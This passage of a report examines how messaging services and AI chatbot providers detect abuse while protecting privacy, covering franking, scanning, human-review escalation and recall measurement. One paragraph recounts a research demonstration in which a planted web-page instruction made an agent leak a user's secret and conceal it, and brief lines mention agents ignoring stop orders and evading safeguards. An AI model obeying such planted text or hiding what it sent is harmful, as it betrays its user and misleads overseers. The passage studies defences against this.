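WhatsApp's owner, Meta, uses similar signals on Facebook and Instagram to keep suspicious adults away from teenagers. Meta (2026) told a US senator that its software analyses dozens of combinations of metadata and public signals, such as a teenager blocking an adult. In 2025 Meta identified more than 265 million Facebook accounts and 135 million Instagram accounts as potentially suspicious. Only a small fraction of these accounts can plausibly belong to abusers. Meta can tolerate such low precision because it mostly limits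 the accounts' ability to find and contact teenagers. It disables an account automatically only when several signals coincide.

### How a recipient can prove what someone sent

Anyone can fake a screenshot of a threat, and a service that can't read messages has no copy to compare it with. Message franking lets the service verify that a reported message was really sent. Facebook Messenger has used it since it first offered encrypted chats in 2016.

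The method relies on a keyed fingerprint, a short code computed from a text and a secret key. Anyone with both can recompute the code. Without the key, the code reveals nothing about the text, and it is practically impossible to find a different text that produces the same code.

Suppose Karl sends Mia the message "I know where you live".

1. Karl's app picks a random key, *k*, and computes *a* = fingerprint(*k*, message).
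2. The app encrypts the message and *k* together, so that only Mia can open them. It sends them to the service with *a* attached outside the encryption.
3. The service can't read the message, but it knows who is sending it, to whom and when. It computes *b* = fingerprint(*S*, *a* + sender + recipient + time), where *S* is a key that only the service has. It then delivers everything to Mia, including *b*.
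4. Mia's app decrypts the message and *k* and computes *a* again. If the result doesn't match, the app rejects the message, so Karl can't attach a false code to a threat.
5. If Mia reports the message, her app sends the service the message, *k*, *a*, *b* and the details of who sent it and when.
6. The service computes both codes again. If *a* matches, Mia hasn't altered the text. If *b* matches, Karl's account really did send it to her at that time.

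Mia can't invent a message, because she would need *S* to produce a valid *b*. The service learns the content of only the message she reports. It doesn't have to store the codes, since Mia's phone keeps them.

Franking depends on a recipient who wants to report. Ghosh and Maniatakos (2026), in *SEEK*, point out that two people who willingly exchange illegal material will not report each other. They propose a system that lets an authorised investigator search stored encrypted messages for a keyword and learn only whether it occurs. In their prototype, searching one week's messages took about two seconds. But the investigator has to know which word to look for, and the system can't detect people who use code words.

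### Which kinds of abuse users report

For *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques* (2022), Pfefferkorn asked online services how they detect abuse. She approached 58 people and analysed answers from 13, who worked or had worked at 11 organisations. Their services ranged from a website with 2,000 monthly users to WhatsApp with 2 billion, and most were not end-to-end encrypted. For each of 12 kinds of abuse, she asked whether metadata, user reports or automated content scanning was the most useful way to detect it.

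| Kind of abuse | Scanning content | Metadata | User reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment and threats | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Hate speech | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Self-harm | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Copyright and similar violations | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| False information | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Phishing and malware | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Terrorism | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Adult pornography | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Bots and fake accounts | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Spam | 3 | 3 | 3 |
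| Grooming and other sexual exploitation of children | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Child sexual abuse images | 7 | 0 | 2 |

The remaining respondents didn't know, declined to answer or said the question didn't apply. User reports came first for nine of the 12 kinds. The result was clearest for harassment, perhaps because victims usually know it has happened.

Child sexual abuse images are the main exception. Many recipients want the images and won't report them, while a program can compare each image with a list of known ones. Poor reporting tools may also contribute, since only eight of the 12 services that let users report abuse inside the app said they had an option for such images.

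With so few respondents, the smaller differences mean little. Three of the four respondents who chose user reports as most useful against bots came from small websites, and among the ten large services, metadata led three to one. Pfefferkorn also recruited many respondents through her own contacts and didn't define "most useful". The answers are therefore experienced opinions about detection, and the survey didn't measure how much abuse each method misses. User reports also produce false alarms. When Twitter tested letting users report misinformation, only about 10% of the reports were actionable.

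*Outside Looking In* (Kamara, Knodel and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, assessed whether each proposed technique preserves the privacy and security that end-to-end encryption promises. It favoured user reports and metadata analysis, which it called effective tools that still need work. Pfefferkorn's respondents broadly agree about user reports but are much less enthusiastic about metadata, which did not rank first outright for any kind of abuse.

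### Reports of child abuse before and after Messenger's encryption

Meta began encrypting Facebook Messenger by default in December 2023 and finished in the summer of 2024. The change provides a rough test of what happens when a very large service can no longer scan messages.

US law requires online platforms to report child sexual abuse material they know about, but does not require them to look for it. The reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the national clearing house.

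| Year | Reports to NCMEC | Incidents in those reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 36.2 million | 36.2 million |
| 2024 | 20.5 million | 29.2 million |
| 2025 | 21.3 million | – |

Reports fell by 15.7 million in 2024, but more than half of that drop came from a change in counting. In March 2024, Meta began to bundle reports about the same viral image or video into one. Souras (2025), in *Testimony of Yiota Souras*, gives NCMEC's count of 29.2 million incidents in the 2024 reports. Adjusted for bundling, the fall was about 7 million, or 19%.

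Souras, NCMEC's chief legal officer, thinks encryption is the most likely cause of the fall that remains after allowing for bundling. With that adjustment, Facebook alone reported about 6.9 million fewer incidents than in 2023. Meta says that grouping viral content "contributed significantly" to the drop in reports. Both can be right, because Souras is explaining the drop in incidents.

Other things also changed in 2024. Google, X, Discord, Microsoft and Synchronoss each reported at least 20% less than in 2023, and NCMEC couldn't explain why. Meta also stopped reporting some images that broke its own rules but weren't illegal, which removed at most 200,000 reports. NCMEC's *2024 CyberTipline data highlights* raises the possibility that moderator layoffs contributed. A law passed in May 2024 expanded what platforms must report to include child sex trafficking and online enticement, in which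 an adult contacts a child for sexual purposes. Trafficking reports from platforms rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025 (Shehan, 2026, *Testimony of Staca Shehan*). NCMEC attributes that rise to the law, not to a sudden increase in the crime.

The small recovery in 2025 is also hard to interpret. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* includes more than 1.1 million reports from Amazon about suspected abuse images in AI training data, and none of those reports contained anything that could help identify an offender or a victim. Meta also sent many duplicate reports in mid-2025 after it expanded scanning on Instagram.

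Encryption therefore probably caused most of Facebook's decline, but nobody has separated Messenger from the rest of Facebook in these totals. The 7 million missing incidents also don't show how many children or offenders were involved, because people share the same files repeatedly. In 2025, only 48% of the reported images and 28% of the reported videos were unique. Pfefferkorn cites a small study by Facebook researchers in which people who shared such material without malicious intent, for example out of outrage, outnumbered malicious sharers three to one.

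Some of the missing reports would still have mattered. According to an internal Meta document unsealed in court and described by IBTimes UK, encryption would have left the company unable to volunteer data to police in 600 child exploitation cases and 1,454 sextortion cases. Those numbers are tiny compared with 7 million, but they are probably a better measure of how much encryption hinders investigators.

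A second test, with a clearer cause, came in December 2020, when EU privacy rules began to prohibit platforms from scanning private messages for abuse. Reports concerning the EU fell by about 58%, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*, and stayed down until a temporary exemption made scanning legal again. Messages had not suddenly become encrypted, so platforms could still use metadata and user reports, but these evidently didn't make up for the lost scanning.

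### Scanning on the user's device

A service could restore some of this detection by scanning on the user's phone (client-side scanning). Before encrypting an image, the app computes its fingerprint and compares it with those of known abuse images. A match can trigger a report. If there is no match, the app encrypts and sends the image as usual.

Supporters of matching can point out that user reports will never work when both sender and recipient want the images. Matching is also narrow. The program checks images against a list of fingerprints and doesn't interpret anything else a person sends. NCMEC's analysts check an image at least three times before adding its fingerprint to the list, which held 12.1 million entries at the end of 2025. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British child protection organisation, says the technology is effective, is already in use and protects privacy. Victims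 are harmed for as long as the images circulate. Shehan describes one girl whose images NCMEC has seen more than 1.4 million times in material that police seized from offenders. A single report can also stop ongoing abuse. In February 2026, police in Louisiana identified an infant victim and arrested the offender within five hours of receiving NCMEC's referral.

Opponents reply that the phone would search its owner's private messages even when nobody suspects the owner of anything. A group of cryptography and security researchers argued in 2021 that this amounts to bulk interception spread across every device. A government could demand that a company add political images to the list the program searches for. Users couldn't check the list, because it contains only fingerprints and the original images are illegal to possess. In August 2021, Apple announced a scheme for scanning photos uploaded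 to its cloud storage, but put it on hold within weeks after protests. Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer, two researchers who had designed a similar system, publicly called their own design dangerous.

The case for scanning is strongest for known images and much weaker for grooming, which software can detect only by judging what people write. If a service carried 10 billion text messages a day and its classifier wrongly flagged one in 10,000, it would produce a million false alarms a day, many of them about families and teenage couples. But matching known images can't find children whose abuse is new, and they need help most urgently. This gives supporters a good reason to want broader scanning, which opponents fear would follow once phones had the software.

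In 2022, the European Commission proposed letting authorities order the scanning of messages, even encrypted ones, a plan critics call "Chat Control". By 1 December 2026, negotiators had provisionally excluded encrypted content, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). The German news site netzpolitik concludes that this should also rule out scanning on the device. The exclusion could still change before the text is final.

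Until the EU agrees on permanent rules, a temporary regulation allows platforms to scan unencrypted messages voluntarily. The previous version expired on 3 April 2026, and the EU adopted a new one in July that lasts until 3 April 2028. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reported that encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal are exempt.

The remaining dispute is about how far voluntary scanning of unencrypted messages may go. At least nine governments want it to cover known images, new images and grooming. The European Parliament wants searches only for known material, only against specific users, and only with prior approval. Talks in late September ended without a deal. In *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update*, Breyer (2026), who opposes scanning, credits that outcome to Parliament's firm stance and public pressure. The next round is due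 on 8 December.

### A conversation without a recipient

Several of these tools would work for AI services. A chatbot provider can check new accounts, monitor volume, and review the names and descriptions of custom chatbots that users publish, much as WhatsApp reviews group descriptions. User reports are harder to copy because the only other party in a chatbot conversation is the model.

Respondents to Pfefferkorn's survey clearly favoured user reports for detecting harassment, hate speech and self-harm. Such messages often reach someone with a reason to report them, such as the victim or a worried friend. If a teenager tells a chatbot that he plans to hurt himself, no friend receives the message. If a man asks a chatbot to help him find his former partner, the woman in danger doesn't know about the conversation, and he won't report himself. An overseer can't rely on user reports in these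 cases, just as a messaging service can't when two people willingly exchange illegal images.

The woman who asked about sleeping tablets doesn't know she has anything to report. If a friend had given her the same advice in a group chat, someone else in the group might have objected. Chatbot users mostly report mistakes they can recognise, such as a program that doesn't run, so a provider that estimated the rate of dangerous medical advice from complaints would probably get a figure that is far too low.

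The model could partly fill the recipient's role, since it processes every message and can raise a flag. But Mia chooses to share a message that Karl sent her, while a model that flags its own user is much closer to scanning, with the same problems of privacy and false alarms. The model is also unlikely to flag its own errors, such as the advice about the sleeping tablets.

Some harm from AI does eventually reach someone other than the user. If a fraudster sends a chatbot-written message over WhatsApp, the target can report it to WhatsApp, but WhatsApp can't tell which model wrote it. Similarly, the 25,000 people who unknowingly talked to Claude's invented personas on dating apps could complain to the app but had no reason to contact Anthropic. Messaging services could pass confirmed scam texts to AI providers, which could search for the conversations that produced them if they still had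 the records.

A version of franking could help where a provider keeps no text or can't see it. For each reply, the system that runs the chatbot could use a secret key to compute a code from the conversation and the time, attach the code to the reply, and then delete its copies of the conversation and code. If the woman later complained, she could submit the conversation with its code, and the provider could confirm that its chatbot had approved the combination. She would still need someone to tell her that the answer was wrong. A pharmacist or doctor is most likely to notice, so a provider that wants to hear about such mistakes should let them submit the conversation too, with the patient's consent.

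## Deciding when to open a conversation

A messaging service can wait for a recipient to hand over an abusive message, but a chatbot provider usually has to decide for itself whether a flag justifies reading someone's conversation, knowing that most flags are wrong. It can limit the harm from wrong flags by escalating in small steps and stopping as soon as a step clears the user.

### From a flag to a person reading

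A human shouldn't open a conversation just because software has labelled it "locating a private person". A man who asks a chatbot every evening where his former partner now lives might get that label 30 evenings in a row, but people tracing a lost school friend or a missing heir would get it too.

Next, a larger model processes all 30 conversations together and answers a narrow question, such as whether the person the user is looking for has tried to avoid him. If the answer is no, the flag closes without any human having read the conversations. If the answer is yes, the model has to cite the messages that support it.

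A reviewer then sees only those messages, with names and places hidden. A line such as "she changed her number after the court order" would be enough for most reviewers to decide. A reviewer who still can't tell asks a second authorised person for permission to read everything. The provider acts only after this review, perhaps by making the chatbot refuse such searches, closing the account or calling the police.

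In an emergency, a reviewer should open the conversation at once and justify doing so afterwards, for example if the machine finds that the man plans to go to her house tonight.

The table sets out one careful way to run the sequence.

| Step | Who decides | What the overseer records | How the user can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic signal | Software, at a threshold the safety team sets | The rule, the score and the time | Only in general, if the provider publishes the kinds of signal it uses |
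| Closer machine inspection | Software, under written instructions | The question, the answer and the messages cited | Not directly, but cleared flags should expire |
| Limited excerpt | One trained reviewer | Who read which messages, and why | Through an outside auditor who checks the access log |
| Full reading | A second authorised person | The reason the excerpt wasn't enough | After a notice, which the provider can delay if it would endanger someone |
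| Action | The reviewer, with a senior colleague for bans and police reports | The rule broken and the evidence | By appeal to someone who took no part in the decision |

Providers publish parts of such a sequence. OpenAI says automated systems analyse content and behaviour on consumer accounts for signs of policy violations, and that users can lose access as a result. Anthropic allows only approved reviewers to read retained text from its most capable models, and deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it. It says it may keep a flagged chat for up to two years, even if the customer has a zero-retention contract. A mistaken flag can therefore reduce a user's privacy even if no person ever follows it up.

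Users can appeal only against decisions they know about, so in practice appeals begin after the provider has acted. Appeals also depend on the text of the conversation, so if the provider never kept it, the user has to supply a copy that the provider can verify, for example with the codes described in the previous section.

### A second check before anyone reads

The closer machine inspection saves far more privacy than any rule about reviewers. The monitor for 10 million accounts described earlier produced 90 true flags and about 10,000 false ones. Suppose a second check catches 80% of the harmful accounts it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones:

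true flags left = 90 × 80% = 72

false flags left = 10,000 × 1% = 100

precision = 72 ÷ (72 + 100) ≈ 42%

overall recall = 72 ÷ 100 harmful accounts = 72%

At ten minutes per account, the second check cuts the reviewers' work from about 210 days to less than four, but it misses 18 harmful accounts that the first monitor had flagged.

Odds give the same result. Before any check, the odds that an account is harmful are about 1 to 100,000. The first monitor multiplies them by 900 (90% ÷ 0.1%) and the second by 80 (80% ÷ 1%):

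0.00001 × 900 × 80 = 0.72

Odds of 0.72 to 1 are a probability of 42%. But we can multiply the two numbers only if the second check's errors are independent of the first's.

Suppose the first monitor flags many novelists because they paste in violent chapters. If the second check also reacts to violence, it will flag most of the same novelists. It might still wrongly flag only 1% of harmless accounts in general, but the harmless accounts it receives are ones that a similar monitor has already wrongly flagged. The table keeps the 72 true flags and varies how many of the first monitor's mistakes the second check repeats.

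| Share of the first monitor's false flags that the second check repeats | False flags left | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 42% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 6.7% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 1.4% |

A provider should test the second check on harmless accounts that the first monitor flagged. If it tested on randomly chosen harmless accounts, it would measure a false-alarm rate of 1% and wrongly expect the result in the first row. Two models from the same family that process the same text will probably share many mistakes. The provider can reduce this overlap by giving the two checks different evidence, such as timing and payment records for the first and the text for the second.

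The second check also can't catch the ten harmful accounts that the first monitor missed, because it never receives them. If both miss the same kinds of harm, their agreement on the same traffic is only weak evidence that they are right. The same caution applies when Claude's concern scores agree with Anthropic's classifiers.

### Weighing the harm against the intrusion

Even at 42% precision, more than half of the people whose conversations a reviewer opens have done nothing wrong. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm. A simple rule is to open a conversation if:

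p × a × H > (1 − p) × C

Here *p* is the probability that the conversation is harmful, *H* is how bad the harm would be, *a* is the chance that reading the conversation would let someone prevent that harm, and *C* is how bad it would be to intrude on an innocent person. The overseer can estimate *p* by checking how often flags with similar scores turned out to be right in past reviews.

The first monitor raises 111 false flags for every true one. Opening every flagged conversation makes sense only if preventing the harm, allowing for the chance of failure, is worth more than 111 intrusions. That would be hard to argue if the suspected harm were spam, but easy if it were a biological attack. After the second check, there are only about 1.4 false flags for every true one. Showing a reviewer two messages instead of thirty evenings of conversation also makes each intrusion smaller, which lowers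 *C*.

It is easy to overlook *a*. If the provider wouldn't act on what it read, or the harm has already happened and can't recur, *a* is zero and nobody should read the conversation. The overseer should also ask whether a less intrusive step would work as well. For example, if a model detects that the chatbot wrongly approved the sleeping tablets, the service could automatically send the woman a correction. She needs it within minutes, and a reviewer would take much longer to reach her conversation.

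A serious weakness of the rule is that it justifies opening almost any conversation if *H* is large enough. Someone who considers a pandemic as bad as ten billion intrusions would have to open every conversation that had a one-in-a-billion chance of being relevant to preventing one. An overseer can guard against this by setting a minimum *p* or limiting how many conversations staff may open each week.

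People who regard privacy as a right would object more fundamentally that nobody may trade one person's confidences for another's safety, however much safety is gained. They needn't reject the rule entirely, since most rights allow exceptions when there is individual suspicion, and a minimum *p* is a way to require it. Looking only at the average intrusion can also hide unfairness, because a few people bear most of it if the same novelists are flagged every month.

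### When the provider has no way to open the text

Some services are built so that the provider can't read a conversation even after it's flagged. One method is confidential computing, in which a processor encrypts part of its memory so that whoever runs the machine can't inspect the data inside. Before sending anything, the user's device requests proof of what software is running there, a process called remote attestation. The processor computes a short code from the software and its settings and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. If the signature is valid and the code matches the expected one, the device opens an encrypted channel into the protected memory.

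Meta uses this approach for AI features in WhatsApp, such as summaries of messages that neither Meta nor WhatsApp can access. The hardware keeps the operator from accessing the data, but it doesn't stop the software running on it from sending that data elsewhere. Someone has to inspect that software, and users have to trust the inspector.

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing looks for misuse across a business customer's interactions without showing the text to OpenAI's staff. The company had been checking each interaction separately, which could miss repeated attempts to get around safeguards, coordination between accounts, or an AI agent that keeps working after its user has told it to stop.

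According to OpenAI, its staff receive only an alert's category and severity, and they use these to decide whether to take action. The customer gets the full alert and can investigate in its own systems. A customer who thinks the alert is wrong can appeal by choosing to share the relevant text.

OpenAI began rolling the system out on September 22, 2026. According to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a summary of the implementation guide by the consultancy Convective, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage when a classifier refers an interaction or a sampling rule selects one. They stay there for 30 days, and the customer must not delete them sooner. OpenAI keeps an index but no copy, and if the customer has turned on its own encryption keys, OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt the record.

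A signal made up of a category and a severity reveals little by itself, but the total grows with the number of signals. Suppose each review can return one of 80 combinations. Each review then reveals at most about 6.3 bits, so a thousand reviews could in principle reveal 6,300 bits, or nearly 800 characters of plain text. Real alerts should reveal far less, because most reviews presumably find nothing.

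The larger problem is checking whether an alert is right. OpenAI may have to act against a customer based only on a model's alert. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), considers the design entirely feasible but verification difficult. In his view, zero retention shifts the work of investigating to the customer.

Sending the full alert to the customer is reasonable if the customer is a bank and the suspect is one of its employees or a thief with a stolen access key. The bank has trained investigators and wants to know about the misuse. Many of the businesses that Anthropic consulted on its own version wanted their own people to review the alerts, since regulations tightly control who may see legal or drug-safety documents. But if the customer itself is running the fraud, the full alert goes to the fraudster. OpenAI sees only a category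 and a severity, plus whatever the fraudster chooses to share in an appeal.

### A log of everything that leaves

Users of such a system also have a verification problem, because they can't see what it tells the provider about them. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes CORDE, a design from the company Acompany that addresses this. Before a user's data can leave protected hardware, the system must record the data's exact contents, the recipient and the stated reason in a log that the user can inspect.

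The AI service and the log run in separate protected environments. Before sending an agent's web search or a safety monitor's alert, the service submits an entry to the log. It sends the data only if it receives confirmation that the entry is permanent.

Each log entry has a number. When a user asks for her records, the log returns a signed statement of the latest number, and her software checks that no entries are missing. A dishonest provider might try to keep two logs, writing to one and showing her the other. To prevent this, her software checks that the AI service is tied to one particular log before she sends anything. It later checks that the records she receives come from that log.

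The researchers demonstrated the system with a planted instruction. A user told an agent a secret, asked it not to pass the secret on, and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained an instruction to send the secret to another address and not mention it, and the agent obeyed. Its answer gave only the opening hours, but the log contained the outgoing request containing the secret.

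The user then reported the incident without revealing the secret. Inside the protected environment, a second AI agent examined the saved conversation to answer the provider's questions. It reported that the planted instruction had caused the leak, and it left out the secret. The system logged that report too before the provider received it. The provider could therefore investigate a specific conversation without any of its staff reading it, but only because the user had noticed the leak and complained.

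Logging added very little delay. Over 723 tasks in which an agent used simulated apps such as Amazon and Spotify, the average time rose from 153.66 to 154.34 seconds, or 0.44%. Both versions ran in protected hardware, so this figure excludes any delay from confidential computing itself. The percentage is also small because the tasks were slow, with the model accounting for nearly all the time. The log took about 0.8 seconds per task, which would be about 5% of the total if the model were ten times as fast.

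If the hardware is sound and the software works as its inspectors believe, a user who successfully retrieves her records knows that they include all the information about her that was sent out, unaltered. In the tests, all 13,402 requests that reached the simulated apps exactly matched a log entry. Shiina and colleagues describe these tests as evidence that the controls work, not as a formal security proof.

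The log doesn't prove that the stated reason was true or that the disclosure was justified. A provider could hide information in an innocent-looking entry, and the researchers assume that it won't because the entry would remain as evidence. The log can't show what a recipient later does with the data, and it doesn't cover leaks through hardware timing. A severe enough crash could make old records unavailable, though the user would get an error message rather than an incomplete list that looks complete. The log protects only people who check it or have software that checks it for them.

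If every safety alert goes into the open log before it reaches the provider, the man looking for his former partner can find out that the system has flagged him before anyone acts. The provider could ask to delay his access to that entry, but users would then have to trust the provider not to delay other entries without good reason. For most alerts, early notice does little harm and gives an innocent person a chance to object, but it is unsuitable for the few investigations in which warning the suspect could endanger someone else.

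### Parents who get alerts instead of transcripts

Parents have a strong reason to notice harm, but a teenager who expects their parents to read everything may stop confiding in the chatbot or switch to one their parents don't know about. Several companies therefore give parents limited reports. In March 2025, Character.AI introduced a weekly email showing a teenager's average daily use and favourite characters. In October 2025, Meta announced that parents would be able to see the topics their teenagers discussed with its AI.

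Reports like these work well for gradual problems. If a report shows that a child spends five hours a day talking to one invented character, a parent can ask about it. But if a 15-year-old spends ten minutes telling a chatbot that she wants to die, her daily total hardly changes, and the report might list the topic as "health" or "emotions", the same label a conversation about an argument with a friend would get.

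OpenAI's alerts are meant for that case. A parent and a teenager must both agree to link their accounts. The parent can then set quiet hours and switch off features such as image generation. OpenAI says linking does not give the parent access to conversations. The teenager can't change settings the parent manages, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*.

For these alerts, software looks for signs that a teenager may be thinking about self-harm, and a small team of specially trained people reviews what it finds. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents. The reviewers presumably read at least part of the conversation. Having strangers read it is a real intrusion, but the review spares families some false alarms and keeps the teenager's exact words from her parents.

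The available evidence suggests that the alerts often fail to arrive. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the US non-profit Common Sense Media, tested them for its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026). Its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, and no alerts came. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports two alerts over the wider set of prompts, presumably on other accounts. OpenAI disputes the findings and defends how it links accounts.

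Two alerts from 450 prompts doesn't mean a recall of 0.4%, because many prompts may not have called for an alert and several may have belonged to one conversation. The lack of alerts on the new accounts is more informative. If the 13 accounts had each been a fair and independent test, zero alerts would be hard to reconcile with a true recall above about 21%. The tests may not have been entirely fair, because OpenAI mentions self-harm but not disordered eating when describing its alerts. A new account also has no history that might help a reviewer recognise a crisis, although a real teenager in trouble may have a new account too.

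The institute worries that the feature gives parents false confidence, and a simple calculation supports this. Suppose 2% of teenagers with linked accounts are in acute distress in a given month. If the alerts catch 20% of them, a month without an alert lowers a parent's estimate of the risk only from 2% to 1.6%. If the alerts catch 90%, it falls to 0.2%. A parent who doesn't know how many cases the alerts catch can't tell how reassuring a month without one is, and should keep asking the teenager how things are going.

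An alert can also do harm when it works. If a teenager is in distress because of violence at home, telling the parent could make things worse. Reviewers should therefore be able to contact someone else instead, such as a crisis service, and should record why they did.

### Never, on a signal, or routinely

The strongest argument for never opening a conversation is that a promise never to do so can hold even if the policy changes, an employee gets curious or someone steals a password. Tetali, an engineer at OpenAI, argues in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption and confidential computing offer stronger guarantees than a policy alone. Tetali also lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges.

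A provider's promise never to open conversations works best when someone else responsible can read them. A bank has compliance staff, so its provider may not need its own reviewers. An individual user has nobody in that role. If only the man searching for his former partner could read his conversations, the full alert about that search would go to him. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that Private Safety Processing doesn't extend to consumer ChatGPT plans, so it avoids this problem.

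When reviewers open conversations that software has flagged, they can catch the software's mistakes. Even in announcing a system that doesn't need its own reviewers, Anthropic says that a person who looks at a flag can confirm real misuse and clear false positives. The main drawback is for people who are never flagged. The provider has to store everyone's conversations for weeks so that reviewers can read a few, and thieves could steal that text or a court could order the provider to hand it over.

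Routine access to conversations can reveal harms that no signal was designed to detect. It is reasonable for a parent sitting beside a nine-year-old, and an employer may need it for some kinds of work. By default, Anthropic stores transcripts of some sessions run on employees' computers. It keeps them for six years and makes them available through its Compliance API, so employers may already have a long record to look through. Employees should know this before they ask Claude about a medical problem at work.

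A provider with millions of users would find it very hard to defend routinely reading their conversations. If one account is harmful for every 100,000 that are not, preventing the harm from that account would have to justify intruding on the other 100,000. Opening a small random sample to measure what the monitor misses is easier to justify, because the sample is useful even if it catches no one.

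The best default for consumer chatbots is therefore to open a conversation only after a signal and a second check, as long as providers publicly report how many conversations their staff open and how many of those turn out to be harmless. Providers rarely report these numbers, and without them users can't tell whether their provider's precision is closer to 42% or to 1%.

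## Measuring what the monitoring misses

If a provider published how many of the conversations its staff opened were harmful, users could calculate its precision. They still couldn't calculate its recall, because the formula includes a number that reviewing flags doesn't provide:

recall = harmful conversations flagged ÷ (harmful conversations flagged + harmful conversations not flagged)

A reviewer who opens 575 flagged conversations and finds 80 dangerous answers can calculate the monitor's precision, which is 14%, but not its recall, because reviewing flagged conversations doesn't reveal how many dangerous answers the monitor missed. Its recall would be 80% if it missed 20 and 10% if it missed 720.

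A monitor can have high accuracy and still miss most of what it is meant to catch. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation but doesn't define "accuracy". Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, tested a simple keyword filter on 1.7 million comments from news sites, about 100,000 of them toxic. The filter classified nearly 95% of the comments correctly but caught only 33% of the toxic ones. A filter that removed nothing would have classified about 94% correctly.

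To estimate recall, an overseer has to learn about the conversations the monitor didn't flag, or create conversations whose contents are already known.

### Planting test conversations

The overseer can write harmful conversations, send them through ordinary-looking accounts and count how many the monitor flags. Reviewers shouldn't know which conversations are tests, or they may review those more carefully.

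To test whether the monitor catches a wrong answer, the overseer has to insert a complete conversation, including the dangerous reply, into the records that the monitor processes. Asking the chatbot about sleeping tablets and painkillers wouldn't work, because the chatbot might answer correctly. The overseer should also insert similar but harmless conversations, such as the one in which the chatbot tells the patient to call his surgeon's office. Otherwise a monitor that flags every mention of both drugs would get a perfect score.

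Planted tests are cheap and intrude on nobody. If the monitor flags 80 out of 100, its recall for conversations of that kind is probably between 71% and 87%. But real harm may be of a different kind. Suppose half of the tests were blatant and the monitor caught all 50, while the other half were subtle and it caught 30. If 90% of real cases are subtle, then:

recall = 10% × 100% + 90% × 60% = 64%

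The tests can't tell the overseer what the real mix is, and they leave out any harm that nobody thought of.

Test accounts may also differ from real ones. The Youth AI Safety Institute received no parental alerts from ChatGPT on its new accounts, although OpenAI had said in August that it was adding notifications about eating disorders to those about self-harm. Fowler (2026) adds in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that some conversations on these accounts lasted up to an hour. The institute's wider testing produced four alerts, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. After the tests, OpenAI disclosed that its systems can take several hours to activate on a newly linked account, though Fowler says that alerts also failed well after that.

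The institute's result is therefore good evidence about a teenager who mentions a crisis for the first time on a new account, but much weaker evidence about one who has confided in ChatGPT for months. An overseer should plant the same conversations on accounts opened at different times and report the results separately.

### Reading unflagged conversations at random

The most direct check is to open a random sample of the conversations that the monitor didn't flag. If a share *p* of them is harmful, the chance that *n* random ones include no harm at all is:

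(1 − p)ⁿ

If 0.1% of conversations were harmful, a random sample of 3,000 would have about a 5% chance of containing none. A reviewer who finds no harm in 3,000 conversations can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 0.1%. But 0.1% of 10 million conversations is 10,000 harmful ones. If the monitor had correctly flagged 80 other cases, its recall could be anywhere from 0.8% (80 ÷ 10,080) to 100%.

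When a sample contains no cases, dividing 3 by the number of conversations read gives a quick estimate of the upper limit on the rate. Dividing 3 by the rate gives the sample size needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Measuring the rate to within a fifth of its true value takes far more reading, because the reviewer has to find about 96 cases. The last column assumes two minutes per conversation.

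| True rate of harm | Conversations for a 95% chance of seeing one case | Conversations to measure the rate to within a fifth | Eight-hour days to have a 95% chance of seeing one case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 9,500 | About 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 96,000 | 12.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 960,000 | 125 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 9.6 million | 1,250 |

Nearly everyone whose conversation a reviewer opens this way has done nothing wrong. Asking for consent is the fairest solution, but people who misuse a chatbot are less likely to agree. If 10% of harmless users consent and only 1% of harmful users do, the sample will show about a tenth of the true rate. Consent works better for finding the chatbot's own mistakes. The woman who asked about sleeping tablets doesn't know anything went wrong, so she has no special reason to refuse.

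Without consent, the overseer needs strict rules. Software could remove account details before a reviewer sees the text, and the provider could cap the sample, log each access and promise not to penalise anyone for what the reviewer finds, except in an emergency. But without account details, the reviewer can no longer connect the pieces of a project spread over many conversations. The reviewer also needs the right expertise, because someone without pharmacy training could read the woman's whole conversation and mark it harmless.

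A risk score can reduce the reading. Wei and colleagues sorted the comments their filter had passed into bands by a classifier's score and sampled each band separately. The best version saved up to half of the labelling. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a similar method at the image-sharing site Pinterest, where it has run daily for over a year. The system draws risky items more often, then corrects for this by giving each one less weight. Applied to conversations, a simple version would be:

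estimated harmful conversations = sum, over the harmful ones in the sample, of 1 ÷ (chance of drawing that conversation)

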